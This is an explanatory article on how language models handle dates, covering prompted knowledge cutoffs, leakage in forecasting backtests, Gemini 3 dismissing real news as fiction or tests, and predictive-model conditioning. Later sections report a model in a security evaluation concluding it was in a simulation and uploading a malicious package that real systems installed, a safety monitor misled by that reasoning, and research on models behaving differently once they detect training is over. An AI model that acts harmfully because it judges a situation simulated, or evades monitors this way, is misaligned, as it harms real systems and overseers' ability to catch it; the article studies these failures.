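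When the prompt states the date, working out an age should be easier than handling the Vietnamese addresses, because it needs only a birth date and today's date, and the model has both. But the model may repeat an age from a remembered article instead of calculating it. Asking it to state today's date before calculating should help for the same reason that an "as of" date in the question does, although none of these experiments tested this.

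### Changes that have nothing to do with time

Stating the date also affects answers to questions that don't depend on it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine open models the same problems and changed only the date in the system prompt, using dates throughout 2024. They had checked that none of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date. The average gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates was 2.5 percentage points on those questions, 4.8 on programming problems and 7.8 on school mathematics. The largest gap was 14 points, for gpt-oss-120b on the mathematics problems.

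The gap between the best and worst dates in a year is bound to be large, and two ordinary days would differ by much less. A fairer measure is the spread of scores relative to their average. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, this was 0.78 percent across dates, 0.78 percent across six rewordings of the system prompt, and 0.75 percent across different orders of the answer options.

The models don't seem to respond to what the date means. No part of the year reliably gave better scores, and a date that raised one model's score raised another's about as often as chance would predict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date acts as noise, like any other small change in wording. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.1, a closed model, whose accuracy varied by up to 4 percent over one week in December 2025. Its scores were identical when the researchers repeated the test with the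 same date.

They recommend that anyone running a benchmark either remove the date from the template or fix it and report it. A fixed date makes scores comparable, but the benchmark then tests the model with a date its users will never see.

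## Can a prompt make a model reason as if it were an earlier year?

A prompt can tell a model built in 2026 that the year is 2019 and that it knows nothing about later events, an instruction researchers call a prompted cutoff. Models mostly comply when a question is directly about something that has changed, such as who holds an office. They comply far less often when a later event only influences the answer, and their "forecasts" of past events are more accurate than they would be if the models didn't know the outcome.

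### Why people want a model from the past

Testing a forecaster on future events is slow. If a model gives a 30 percent chance of a recession by the end of 2027, nobody can score that forecast until 2028. Backtesting is faster because the tester asks for forecasts of events that are already over, as investors have long done when testing trading rules on old share prices. But unlike a trading rule, a language model has been trained on many accounts of events such as the 2008 crash.

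Forecasting tests can use events after a model's training cutoff, since its training data doesn't include the outcomes, but a new model has only a few months of such events. A comparison of several models can use only events after the latest of their cutoffs. Prompting a model to ignore everything after an earlier date would make decades of events usable, if it worked, and researchers do rely on such prompts. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), a study of trading tests, uses a baseline prompt that gives the model one company's financial data as of a certain date and includes the instruction "do not use any knowledge about events after" that date.

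Prompting a model to reason as if it were 2018 doesn't change its weights. A model trained on text up to 2026 therefore has to work out which of the things it learned date from after 2018 and keep them from influencing its answer. Since many training documents are undated, it may not have learned when a fact became public. A model trained only on text from before 2019 has no later information to exclude.

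A novelist who asks for a diary entry from 1912 only needs the text to contain nothing the diarist couldn't have known, but a backtest requires that later events have no effect on the forecast, even one that doesn't show in the text.

Training a separate model for each year, using only text up to that year, is more thorough than prompting. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this with about 100 billion tokens per model. Models built this way are much smaller than commercial ones, so results for them may not apply to the large models people want to test.

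### Events that the question doesn't mention

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge cutoffs set by a prompt on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. One of their two prompts states that the model's memory ends on December 31 of a given year. It instructs the model to assume it never learned anything later, think silently and give only the answer. The other prompt allows step-by-step thinking but forbids reasoning about any later event or trend.

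The study used three sets of questions. The prompt counted as successful on the multiple-choice sets if the model changed its answer after receiving it, and on the word meanings if the model's definition moved closer to the older sense.

| What the questions test | Number | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed | 675 | Is TikTok accessible in India? (Yes, before 2020) | 82.5% |
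| Words that changed meaning | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (The sound of a clock) | 70.0% |
| Consequences of a later event | 689 | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2020, as planned in 2018) | 19.2% |

The Tokyo question shows why the last set is much harder. The Games took place in 2021 because of COVID-19, but the question doesn't mention the pandemic. To answer "2020", the model has to recognize that its usual answer depends on an event it isn't supposed to know about.

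Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on this set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 percent of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53 percent, compared with 13 to 20 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

A model can fail a question in this set without using later knowledge. When a model is prompted to answer as if it were 2021 and asked about NVIDIA's share price in 2023, the expected answer is "gradual growth". An optimistic investor in 2021 could have predicted faster growth without knowing anything about ChatGPT.

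Models also sometimes use later knowledge when answering direct questions. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model given a cutoff of December 31, 2011, that wrote that Facebook went public in May 2012. At the end of 2011, the press was only speculating about a share sale.

### Asking the model to recall its cutoff first

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the first of these prompts by having the model write something before it answers. In self-recall, the model writes one short sentence stating its cutoff and the restriction it is under. In question-recall, the sentence gives facts relevant to the question, with their years. The combination that worked best overall puts self-recall first.

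The table shows how often each model chose the answer that fits the earlier date on the questions about consequences of a later event.

| Model | Cutoff prompt only | With "think step by step" | With both recall sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The sentence about the cutoff produced most of the gain by itself. On facts that changed, the two recall sentences added 12 points for Llama and 10 for GPT-4o but lowered gpt-oss's score by 2. On word meanings, they added 0 to 4 points.

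With the same prompt and question set, GPT-4o changed its answer 14 percent of the time in the experiment by Gao and colleagues but 57 percent of the time in the one by Asai and colleagues. The later study dropped questions that any of its models got wrong without a cutoff, and it offered four answer choices where the earlier paper describes two. Whatever the reason for the gap, it is larger than any gain from the recall sentences, so the comparisons within each table are more reliable than the rates themselves.

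Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the 13th. They set the cutoff zero to nine years before each event and asked Llama 3.3 whether an event with that name had ever occurred. The recall sentences raised success from 72.0 to 89.5 percent. But the correct answer at all of those cutoffs is "no", so a prompt that only made the model say "no" more often would also score well.

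Some sample answers still contain information from after the supposed cutoff. One question asks whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender, and the model's knowledge supposedly ends in December 2020. In the step-by-step version, the model gave the date of the parliamentary vote (June 9, 2021), then stated that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "No". The test counts that as a success. In another case, the model was supposed to know nothing from 2003 or later. It wrote that its knowledge was limited to the years before 2003, then gave a full modern definition of "flash mob". Asai and colleagues warn that their method "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

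### Forecasts that are too good

A more demanding test measures how accurate the model's forecasts are, rather than judging what it writes. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and instructed them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Of these, 201 were settled before all of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably read the outcomes, and 276 were settled after all of the cutoffs. If the prompt had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap between them. It closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions,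 but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, where the press covers outcomes heavily.

The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. More than 98 percent of their explanations under the prompt contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. The gap was larger for reasoning models (0.086) than for the others (0.064), although reasoning models did better than ordinary models in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The two results are probably compatible. A reasoning model is better at working out what someone in 2018 would have answered, which it can do while knowing the truth, but that skill doesn't prevent the truth from affecting the probabilities it gives.

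A serious objection to measuring leaks this way is that models legitimately know more about the period near their cutoff, so they should forecast events soon after it better than events a year later. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models can't have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. The largest difference, measured relative to the crowd's forecast, was 0.061, almost as large as the gap Li and colleagues found for ordinary models.

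Some of the gap may therefore not be leakage. But legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas Li and colleagues found sudden drops in accuracy at the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 a worse 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could know. These results are much better evidence of leakage than the overall gap, though they cover only two models.

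Li and colleagues advise against any backtest on events before the cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie think such tests are usable if the tester can estimate the leak. One way to do this is to compare the model with a similar one whose training data ended before the events. The comparison model has to be a close match, because a much weaker one makes the leak look larger than it is.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much of a model's stated reasoning depends on later facts. They split each explanation into single claims, checked when each claim became public, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. With only a date instruction in the prompt, later facts made up 5.2 percent of the reasoning for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7 percent for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. These shares are small, but the method detects only influences that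 the model writes down.

Giving the models a web search limited to earlier dates raised the shares to 13.1, 8.9 and 4.7 percent. Web pages often have unreliable dates, and people edit them after publication, so a search tool can reintroduce knowledge that the prompt is supposed to exclude.

### The same figures under two dates

Economists can look for leaks without knowing what a model remembers. In *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from Russia's central bank, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) give a model the same economic figures twice and change only the date.

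One prompt places the model on November 15, 2008, and says that the US central bank's interest rate is 1 percent, the economy has grown 0.8 percent in a year, and prices have risen 3.7 percent. The other prompt gives the same figures but places the model in February 2030. Both instruct the model to use no knowledge from after November 2005 except these figures. The model then forecasts the interest rate, inflation or growth a year ahead. If it follows the instruction, the two sets of forecasts should look the same.

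Eliseev and Seleznev did this with Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. All three models failed on all three quantities, and the forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the 2020 pandemic.

With the 2008 date, the models mostly read the figures as the start of a recession. With the 2030 date, they worried more about inflation. Kimi-K2 often referred openly to events after the cutoff, such as stress in the financial system. DeepSeek-V3.1 instead argued that such a low interest rate points to a weak economy. That argument doesn't look suspicious on its own, but the model weighed the same rate differently when the year was 2030.

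The prompt is a little confusing, which could explain some of the failures. Someone living in November 2008 would know that banks were failing, so the model may have treated "today" as the true limit of its knowledge. A second version removes this ambiguity by setting the cutoff to the same day as "today", but the models failed that too. In one response, Qwen3 was forecasting from August 2008 but used the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. However, this version can't separate knowledge of the future from ordinary background knowledge about 2008.

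The models could also be reacting to the year 2030 itself. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev varied the fake date up to 2035, with a cutoff close to the models' release. In most cases the forecasts changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates, though some of Qwen3's forecasts depended on the month.

### Figures from no particular date

A model can also fail because it doesn't know when it learned something. The US government publishes a first estimate of each quarter's economic growth and revises it several times, so a forecaster at the time has only the early figure. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for the first and revised figures for 1980 to 2019. They then calculated which mixture of the two published figures best matched its answers.

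| What they asked for | Weight on the first estimate | Weight on the revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 66% | 34% |
| Revised figure | 41% | 59% |

The model's answers blended the two figures in both cases, and the request changed only the proportions. This is understandable, because text that mentions growth in some quarter of 1995 often doesn't make clear which version it uses. As a result, a model playing a forecaster in 1995 starts from a figure that includes later corrections.

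Crane and colleagues also asked the model, for each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, which figure was the latest published for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2 percent of the days, most answers for at least one indicator gave a figure that hadn't been published yet. Telling the model to give the newer figure whenever it was at least 51 percent sure improved the answers about construction spending but worsened those about inflation. Putting the correct figures in the prompt, as Eliseev and Seleznev did, avoids these errors but not the other leaks.

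### A 2019 forecast of travel in 2020

Suppose someone tells a current model that the date is November 2019 and that it knows nothing after that, then asks whether fewer people will fly in 2020 than in 2019. A forecaster at the time would have expected passenger numbers to grow by a few percent, and might have put the chance of a fall at 4 percent, but air travel collapsed that year.

A model given text from an earlier year can still mention later events. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked about risks for 2020. "COVID-19", a name that didn't exist in 2019, appeared in 6.8 percent of the outputs. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" were 3.6 times as common as when they asked about risks for 2019. Telling the model not to use future information did not eliminate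 the problem.

A newer model will probably avoid the name. It might still list disease outbreaks as the top risk to airlines, which a reader could mistake for foresight.

The leak could also be confined to the number. Imagine a sensible answer about fuel prices and trade disputes that puts the chance of a fall at 20 percent. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a mixture:

leaked forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

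Here *w* is the share of the distance to the truth that the leak covers. The outcome is 1, because travel did fall, so 0.20 = (1 − *w*) × 0.04 + *w*, which gives *w* = 1/6. The Brier score is 0.96² = 0.92 for the honest forecast and 0.80² = 0.64 for the leaked one. Moving the forecast a sixth of the way to the truth therefore lowers its Brier score by 31 percent.

A leak that moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome removes *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error, so a leak that covers half the distance removes 75 percent. The error falls most for events that surprised everyone, because a forecast without the leak has the most error there. A backtest that includes 2020 could therefore make a model look like an excellent forecaster because of leaks too faint to find in its answers.

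The model could also err in the other direction, predicting growth with more confidence than anyone had in 2019 in order to seem ignorant. That would worsen its score, but the error would still come from information about what happened.

### Scenes set in the past

Later knowledge can also affect the answer when a prompt only sets a scene. If someone writes "It is 2007, and you are advising a family on buying a house", a model may get the president, the phones and the mortgage rates right, but its advice to be wary of house prices may still draw on what happened in 2008. This is usually harmless in fiction, but it would be misleading in a lesson about why so many people borrowed heavily, because it makes the risk look more obvious than it was.

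A user who wants to limit this can ask the model to state its cutoff before it answers, and can supply documents from the time so that it relies less on memory. Removing names and dates from those documents is of limited use, since models still identified 70 percent of the companies when Sarkar and Vafa took the company names out of investor calls. It may help more to rerun the prompt with the same facts and a different year, as in the fake date tests, and see whether the advice changes.

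## What do models do with evidence that it is later than they think?

Most chatbots accept a date in the prompt even if it is later than the one they would have guessed. Some reject it, along with any evidence that supports it. The best-documented cases come from Google's Gemini 3 models, which in their written reasoning have dismissed real news as forgery, fiction or part of a test.

### Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025

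The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 Pro a day before Google released it on November 18, 2025, and posted an account that *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reprints. When he told the model that it was 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it or playing an elaborate joke. He sent it articles and images from after the date it assumed, and it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". When he sent Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

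Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he had been right. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) adds that the model had insisted it was still 2024. After searching, it apologized and commented on news it had missed, including Nvidia's $4.54 trillion valuation.

The search probably worked because the results didn't come from Karpathy. A user can forge an article or a picture, so the model could dismiss each new item he sent as another fake. The results of a search that the model runs itself are much harder to forge. But this was one conversation, and Karpathy suspected that he had an early version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt, which may have given the model a reason to think he was wrong.

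In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes how Gemini 3 Pro rejected the correct date in its system prompt. She had asked it to edit an issue, and the prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, the model treated that date as the future, placed the "real world" in 2023 or 2024, and concluded that her newsletter was fiction. It also doubted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier, was a real model. In another conversation, the model denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed.

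Blair knew the model had read her work as fiction only because Google shows users a lightly summarized version of the model's reasoning. The reply contained the edits she had asked for and no hint of the misreading. This mistake could affect the quality of the edits. According to its reasoning, the model was checking for flow, clarity and internal consistency, and it would have little reason to check the facts in a piece it thought was invented.

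### Doubting its own search results

A search tool doesn't always solve the problem, despite Karpathy's experience. In February 2026, a user shared excerpts of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about questions it had searched the web to answer.

| Question | How the reasoning explained what it found |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | Satire or an alternate reality, since the pages were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term |
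| Which language models are at the frontier? | Speculation about invented future models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 |
| Did the vice president host a talk show from the White House? | Simulated results, meant to test how the model handles imaginary scenarios |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | A request for predictions, a fictional setting or a wrong system clock |

The prompt for the talk show question gave the correct date, February 12, 2026, but the model mistakenly took it as further evidence of a simulation.

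The final answers were nearly always reasonable. For example, the model correctly named the head of the department after treating the question as a hypothetical. Its disbelief mostly added time and computation, but it also made the right answer depend on the model's willingness to reason from evidence it did not believe.

### Why a true date can look false

Google states that the training data of Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, ends in January 2025. Some of that data must mention November 2025, but none of it is a real report of that month's events. The mentions come from forecasts, novels, event schedules, sample data for software, typing errors, and pages dated by computers with wrong clocks. A model trained on such text learns that a document dated after its training cutoff is not an ordinary account of real events.

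Inferring that evidence of a later date is fiction or error makes sense for a base model but not for a chatbot, whose users all write after its training cutoff. How strongly a model should favor these explanations depends on how much genuine later text it expects to see.

The explanations Gemini gives in its reasoning support this account, because satire, hypotheticals, requests for predictions and wrong clocks are all common sources of false dates in training text. But other companies' models were also trained on data in which every later date was a forecast, fiction or an error, and they don't all react this way.

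Another explanation, from Blair, is that post-training taught Gemini 3 to suspect that it is being tested. During a casual coding task, she asked the model how likely it was to be in an evaluation, and its answers ranged from 10 to 65 percent. In other conversations, it often put the chance that its environment was simulated above 99 percent. She suspects that Google's reinforcement learning used too many test-like tasks, and that nobody corrected the model's suspicion because it helped the model score well on benchmarks. If so, an unexpected date is one of many details that the model can take as evidence of a test.

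### An experiment with different teachers

In 2026, Google DeepMind tested several possible causes of the trait, which it called date confusion. Its researchers wrote 800 prompts that each asked for a summary of a document dated 2026. An automatic grader then checked whether the model expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that it was really 2026. The score is the percentage of responses that expressed this doubt.

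The researchers had already found that most of Gemini's safety-related behavior is in place before reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and they scored about the same as the finished products on the team's safety tests, including a measure of how often a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. This is evidence against the simplest form of Blair's explanation, because the suspicion was already present before reinforcement learning on Gemini 3 itself.

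It also made SFT the natural place to look for the cause of date confusion. Companies commonly use another model, called the teacher, to write the example answers for SFT. The researchers took the base model of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show date confusion. They trained the base model on the same prompts four times, each time with answers from a different source:

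- the original Olmo answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written
- Gemini 3.1 Pro
- Kimi K2.5
- GLM 5.1

The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed date confusion, while the one trained on the original Olmo answers did not. Training on Kimi's or GLM's answers gave results similar to training on Olmo's. In general, models trained on higher-scoring teachers scored higher, though always lower than the teachers themselves.

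All four versions had the same pretraining and the same prompts, so the difference must come from the answers. Pretraining on text in which later dates are false is therefore not enough to make a model reject them. The doubts may still come from pretraining, with SFT determining whether the assistant voices them, much as SFT determines the year a model states in van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments.

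The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers. When they randomly gave each prompt either Gemini's or Olmo's answer, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They also found that the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date mattered more than the rest.

| Answers to the 734 prompts with dates | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
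| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini | Yes, almost as before |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo | No |

Swapping the answers to 7 percent of the prompts was enough to add or remove the trait. A random swap of that size would have changed the score only slightly. Deleting the same prompts instead had almost no effect.

This is surprising because deleting bad examples is the obvious way to remove bad behavior. A model with no examples of how to respond to dates has to generalize from the other 9,266 answers, all written by Gemini. The researchers suggest two ways date confusion could survive. The model may infer what sort of assistant would write such answers, and that assistant also doubts dates. Or the remaining answers may contain milder forms of the same doubt that the grader missed. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

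They also tried changing the answers for the 2,327 prompts where either answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. If a general suspicion of tests caused date confusion, this should have had a large effect, especially since there were three times as many of these prompts as prompts with dates. But the effect on date confusion was no larger than expected from the number of prompts changed. In this model, at least, doubting the date seems to be a separate habit from suspecting a simulation.

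The experiment traces the habit to the teacher but doesn't explain how the teacher acquired it. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have learned it from an earlier teacher, or from reinforcement learning of the kind Blair suspects. The researchers note that a teacher's behavior is fairly easy to pass on, however the teacher acquired it. This also helps developers who want to remove date disbelief. They should probably keep the prompts that mention dates and replace the answers with ones that treat the dates sensibly.

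### The same clue, used correctly

A model can notice that a text is newer than its training data without concluding that the text is fake. In a revised version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann showed news articles to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and asked whether each could be part of its pretraining data. GPT-4 classified every article correctly by comparing its date with the training cutoff. Even with all explicit dates removed, it could use clues in the text to pick out later articles. In one case it noted that a person in the article had held a different job during GPT-4's pretraining.

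Ngo and colleagues studied this because of a safety concern. A model with goals its developers don't want might behave well during training, to avoid having those goals changed, and differently once people are using it. To do that, it has to know whether it is still being trained, and a date after its training cutoff is an obvious clue. They cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave when the prompt gave a different year, and the behavior often survived later safety training. They also note that their own test covers only pretraining data. Text from after the cutoff could still appear in post-training, so recognizing it doesn't prove that training is over.

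GPT-4 and Gemini 3 each identified a text as later than its training data. GPT-4 inferred that it hadn't been trained on the text, while Gemini inferred that the text wasn't real. The comparison favors GPT-4, because Ngo and colleagues asked it directly about training data, which pointed it toward the right inference. Nobody had prompted Gemini to consider that its data might be old.

### True news denied

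The United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Journalists at *Wired* asked several chatbots about it within hours. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?*, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes another answer, apparently from the search service Perplexity, that cited "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios" as the cause. Claude and Gemini answered correctly, and so did ChatGPT two days later, when it searched the web.

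Gemini 3 gave much the same excuses for the date. *Wired* called the wrong answers expected behavior given the models' training cutoffs, but a cutoff only explains why a model has no record of an event. To deny the event, the model also has to assume that nothing has happened since its data ended, or that it would know if something had. The models could just as easily have answered, truthfully, that they had no record of the event but that it may have happened after their training data ended.

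### Real systems taken for a test

Dates also played a part in three security incidents at Anthropic, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these evaluations, Claude models had to break into fictional companies' computers to find a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online.

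In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, the model noted in its reasoning that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognize the organizations that issued the sites' genuine security certificates. It also took the systems' calendars, which showed 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

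In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment with more examples of this reasoning. When the investigators replayed the run and asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5 percent and gave a "simulated clock" as one reason. In another incident, an unreleased research model used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real. It speculated that the exercise was running in a sealed copy of the internet set to a future date. In simulated tests that Anthropic later built to provoke such reasoning, a model argued that certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025.

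The prompts had already told the models that everything was simulated, and Mythos 5 seems to have looked for reasons to carry on, so it would be wrong to blame the incidents on dates. When the investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run, one at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labeled only 1 percent that way. When the investigators edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real, the model kept going at about the same rate. It gave up its original plan only after a line stating outright that a server was on the public internet. The 2026 date was a convenient argument for carrying on, though not the only one, and a model that expected to be running a year or more after its training data ended wouldn't have had that argument.

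The assessment also gives Blair's explanation some support, at least for Claude. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company thinks this may bias its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. So the causes of disbelief may well differ between companies.

Anthropic's results count against the theory that a model will behave well if it always thinks it is being tested. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results may overstate how harmfully they would act in real use.

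False beliefs in a model's reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed.

### When doubt is reasonable

A model shouldn't believe every date it receives, since the clock supplying it can be wrong. *The Date You Didn't Set* tested six open models with January 1, 1970, and January 1, 2000, which a misconfigured clock can supply. The models' scores on four benchmarks moved by between −6.2 and +5.2 percentage points, about as much as with randomly chosen dates. Both dates had to be wrong because they fall before the end of every model's training data, but the models mostly continued with the tasks.

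More extreme dates sometimes lowered models' scores. The same study searched for the dates that changed each model's output the most, and a date in the year 3846 cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of exam questions from 70.8 to 34.3 percent. Only the two Llama models had large losses, and they mostly began refusing to answer. The questions had nothing to do with the date, so refusing was unhelpful even when the year was implausible.

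People also supply false dates on purpose, for example when they write a novel, check how software handles a leap year, or run experiments like the fake date tests. Arguing about the real year doesn't help any of these users. A model can work with a stated date without being certain of it.

When the date does matter, a model can reject a date before its training cutoff and doubt one decades after it. Gemini 3 rejected dates about a year after its cutoff, though those should have been the least surprising.

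Claims about events deserve more caution than claims about the date. On any given day, the capture of a head of state is improbable, and a user who reports one may be repeating a rumor. A model without a search tool can't check the report, so it makes sense to neither confirm nor deny the event, as Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 instructs. But the model can be almost certain that time has passed since its training data ended, and that some improbable things have happened in the meantime.

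A model that can't tell whether a situation is real can still compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Mythos 5 broke into a security company's database because it treated a real registry as simulated. If it had instead treated a simulated registry as real, it would have failed an exercise.

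## Why does the assumed date decide which world a conditional describes?

A page headed "March 14, 2027" could be a news report from that day, a forecast written in 2025, or the opening of a novel. A language model continuing the page has to guess which, and its guess depends on the training cutoff it assumes. Depending on that guess, it may describe the world it expects in 2027, the world of 2025 under a later date, or something invented.

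This is a practical problem for anyone who uses a model as a predictor, meaning a forecaster of text with no aims of its own. The text they enter is a conditional. The model treats it as something somebody has observed and predicts what comes next.

### A camera that stops recording

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) set out this view at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They were interested in it because they thought a model that only predicts text might do useful research more safely than one that pursues goals.

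They start from a thought experiment about a program that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens showing the diamond still in place, the program should predict a picture of a diamond, because it predicts the recording, which may differ from what is in the vault.

In this analogy, a language model's camera is everything between the world and the training data. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, crawlers collect part of it, and filters discard much of that. A good predictor needs some model of both the world and this process, since both affect which words come next.

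A predictive model infers what most likely produced a conditional. For example, if the conditional is a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while one with information that he grew up there may infer that there was an earthquake.

A language model also has to infer the date of a text in this way. The vault program always predicts later frames from earlier ones, so it never has to infer its place in time. A language model learns from documents in no particular order, and Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the time of collection becomes a hidden variable that the model has to estimate.

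A predictor's estimate of when its data ends limits what words like "now" and "next year" can mean. For example, if it is sure its data ends in June 2026, it can date the reopening in the undated sentence "The museum will reopen next year" to 2027 at the latest. It will usually choose a much earlier year, because most of its documents are older than that. But if someone pastes in the same sentence from a new press release in February 2027, the museum will reopen in 2028, a year this predictor has ruled out.

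### Genuine, misdated or made up

When a text does carry a date, the model has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a corpus that reaches March 2027, 1 document in 200 is a genuine text from that month. Fictional and misdated documents with the same date make up 1 in 20,000 of any corpus, whenever it ends. If the model gives probability *r* to its data reaching March 2027, then

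P(genuine) = (*r* × 1/200) ÷ (*r* × 1/200 + 1/20,000)

| Probability that the data reaches March 2027 | Probability that the text is genuine |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 |

The text is the same in every row, but the model should continue it as a real report two times out of three at 2 percent and only one time in eleven at 0.1 percent.

The two continuations would differ in content as well as tone. For example, a model whose data actually ends in June 2026 might be given a column about "this year's French presidential election." If the column is genuine, the model should project the candidates and polls nine months forward. If someone made it up in 2025, the politicians should be those who were prominent that year, and the events should probably be more dramatic.

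Further details in the prompt can change the odds. At 0.1 percent, they are ten to one against the text being genuine, so a detail ten times as common in genuine texts as in invented ones makes them even. Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding such details. For a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious work or an April Fools' joke, they would add that people saw it on several days, that it didn't first appear on April 1, and that reliable news outlets covered it.

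Adding detail does not help in the last row, where a genuine text from March 2027 is impossible by assumption. Hubinger's team worry about this case in particular, because if a model learns that its camera has a strict time limit, it may be impossible to get predictions from it beyond that limit.

It isn't obvious what *r* should be. A model that knew its data ended in June 2026 could put it close to zero. But pretraining text comes from many dates, so it's easy to imagine a corpus that runs a little later, and developers do fine-tune pretrained models on newer text. Hubinger's team give the example of a model pretrained on data from 2021 and then fine-tuned on real data from 2022. That model would be right to expect text from after its pretraining. A model that places the end of its data too early, as many do, will also put *r* too low.

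Another possible explanation for a very unlikely text is that somebody wrote it as a prompt. Models have seen many prompts in their training data, and a predictor that recognizes one may extend the prompt as a person would, which is useless to whoever wrote it. Attaching a time and a web address may make the text look more like a real observation, but people can make those up too.

### An altered present or a real future

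Some conditionals give no date but describe something that hasn't happened yet. Hubinger and colleagues are interested in conditioning on a paper that fully solves AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They would like to ask a predictor for research from, say, 2050, so that its insights are available sooner.

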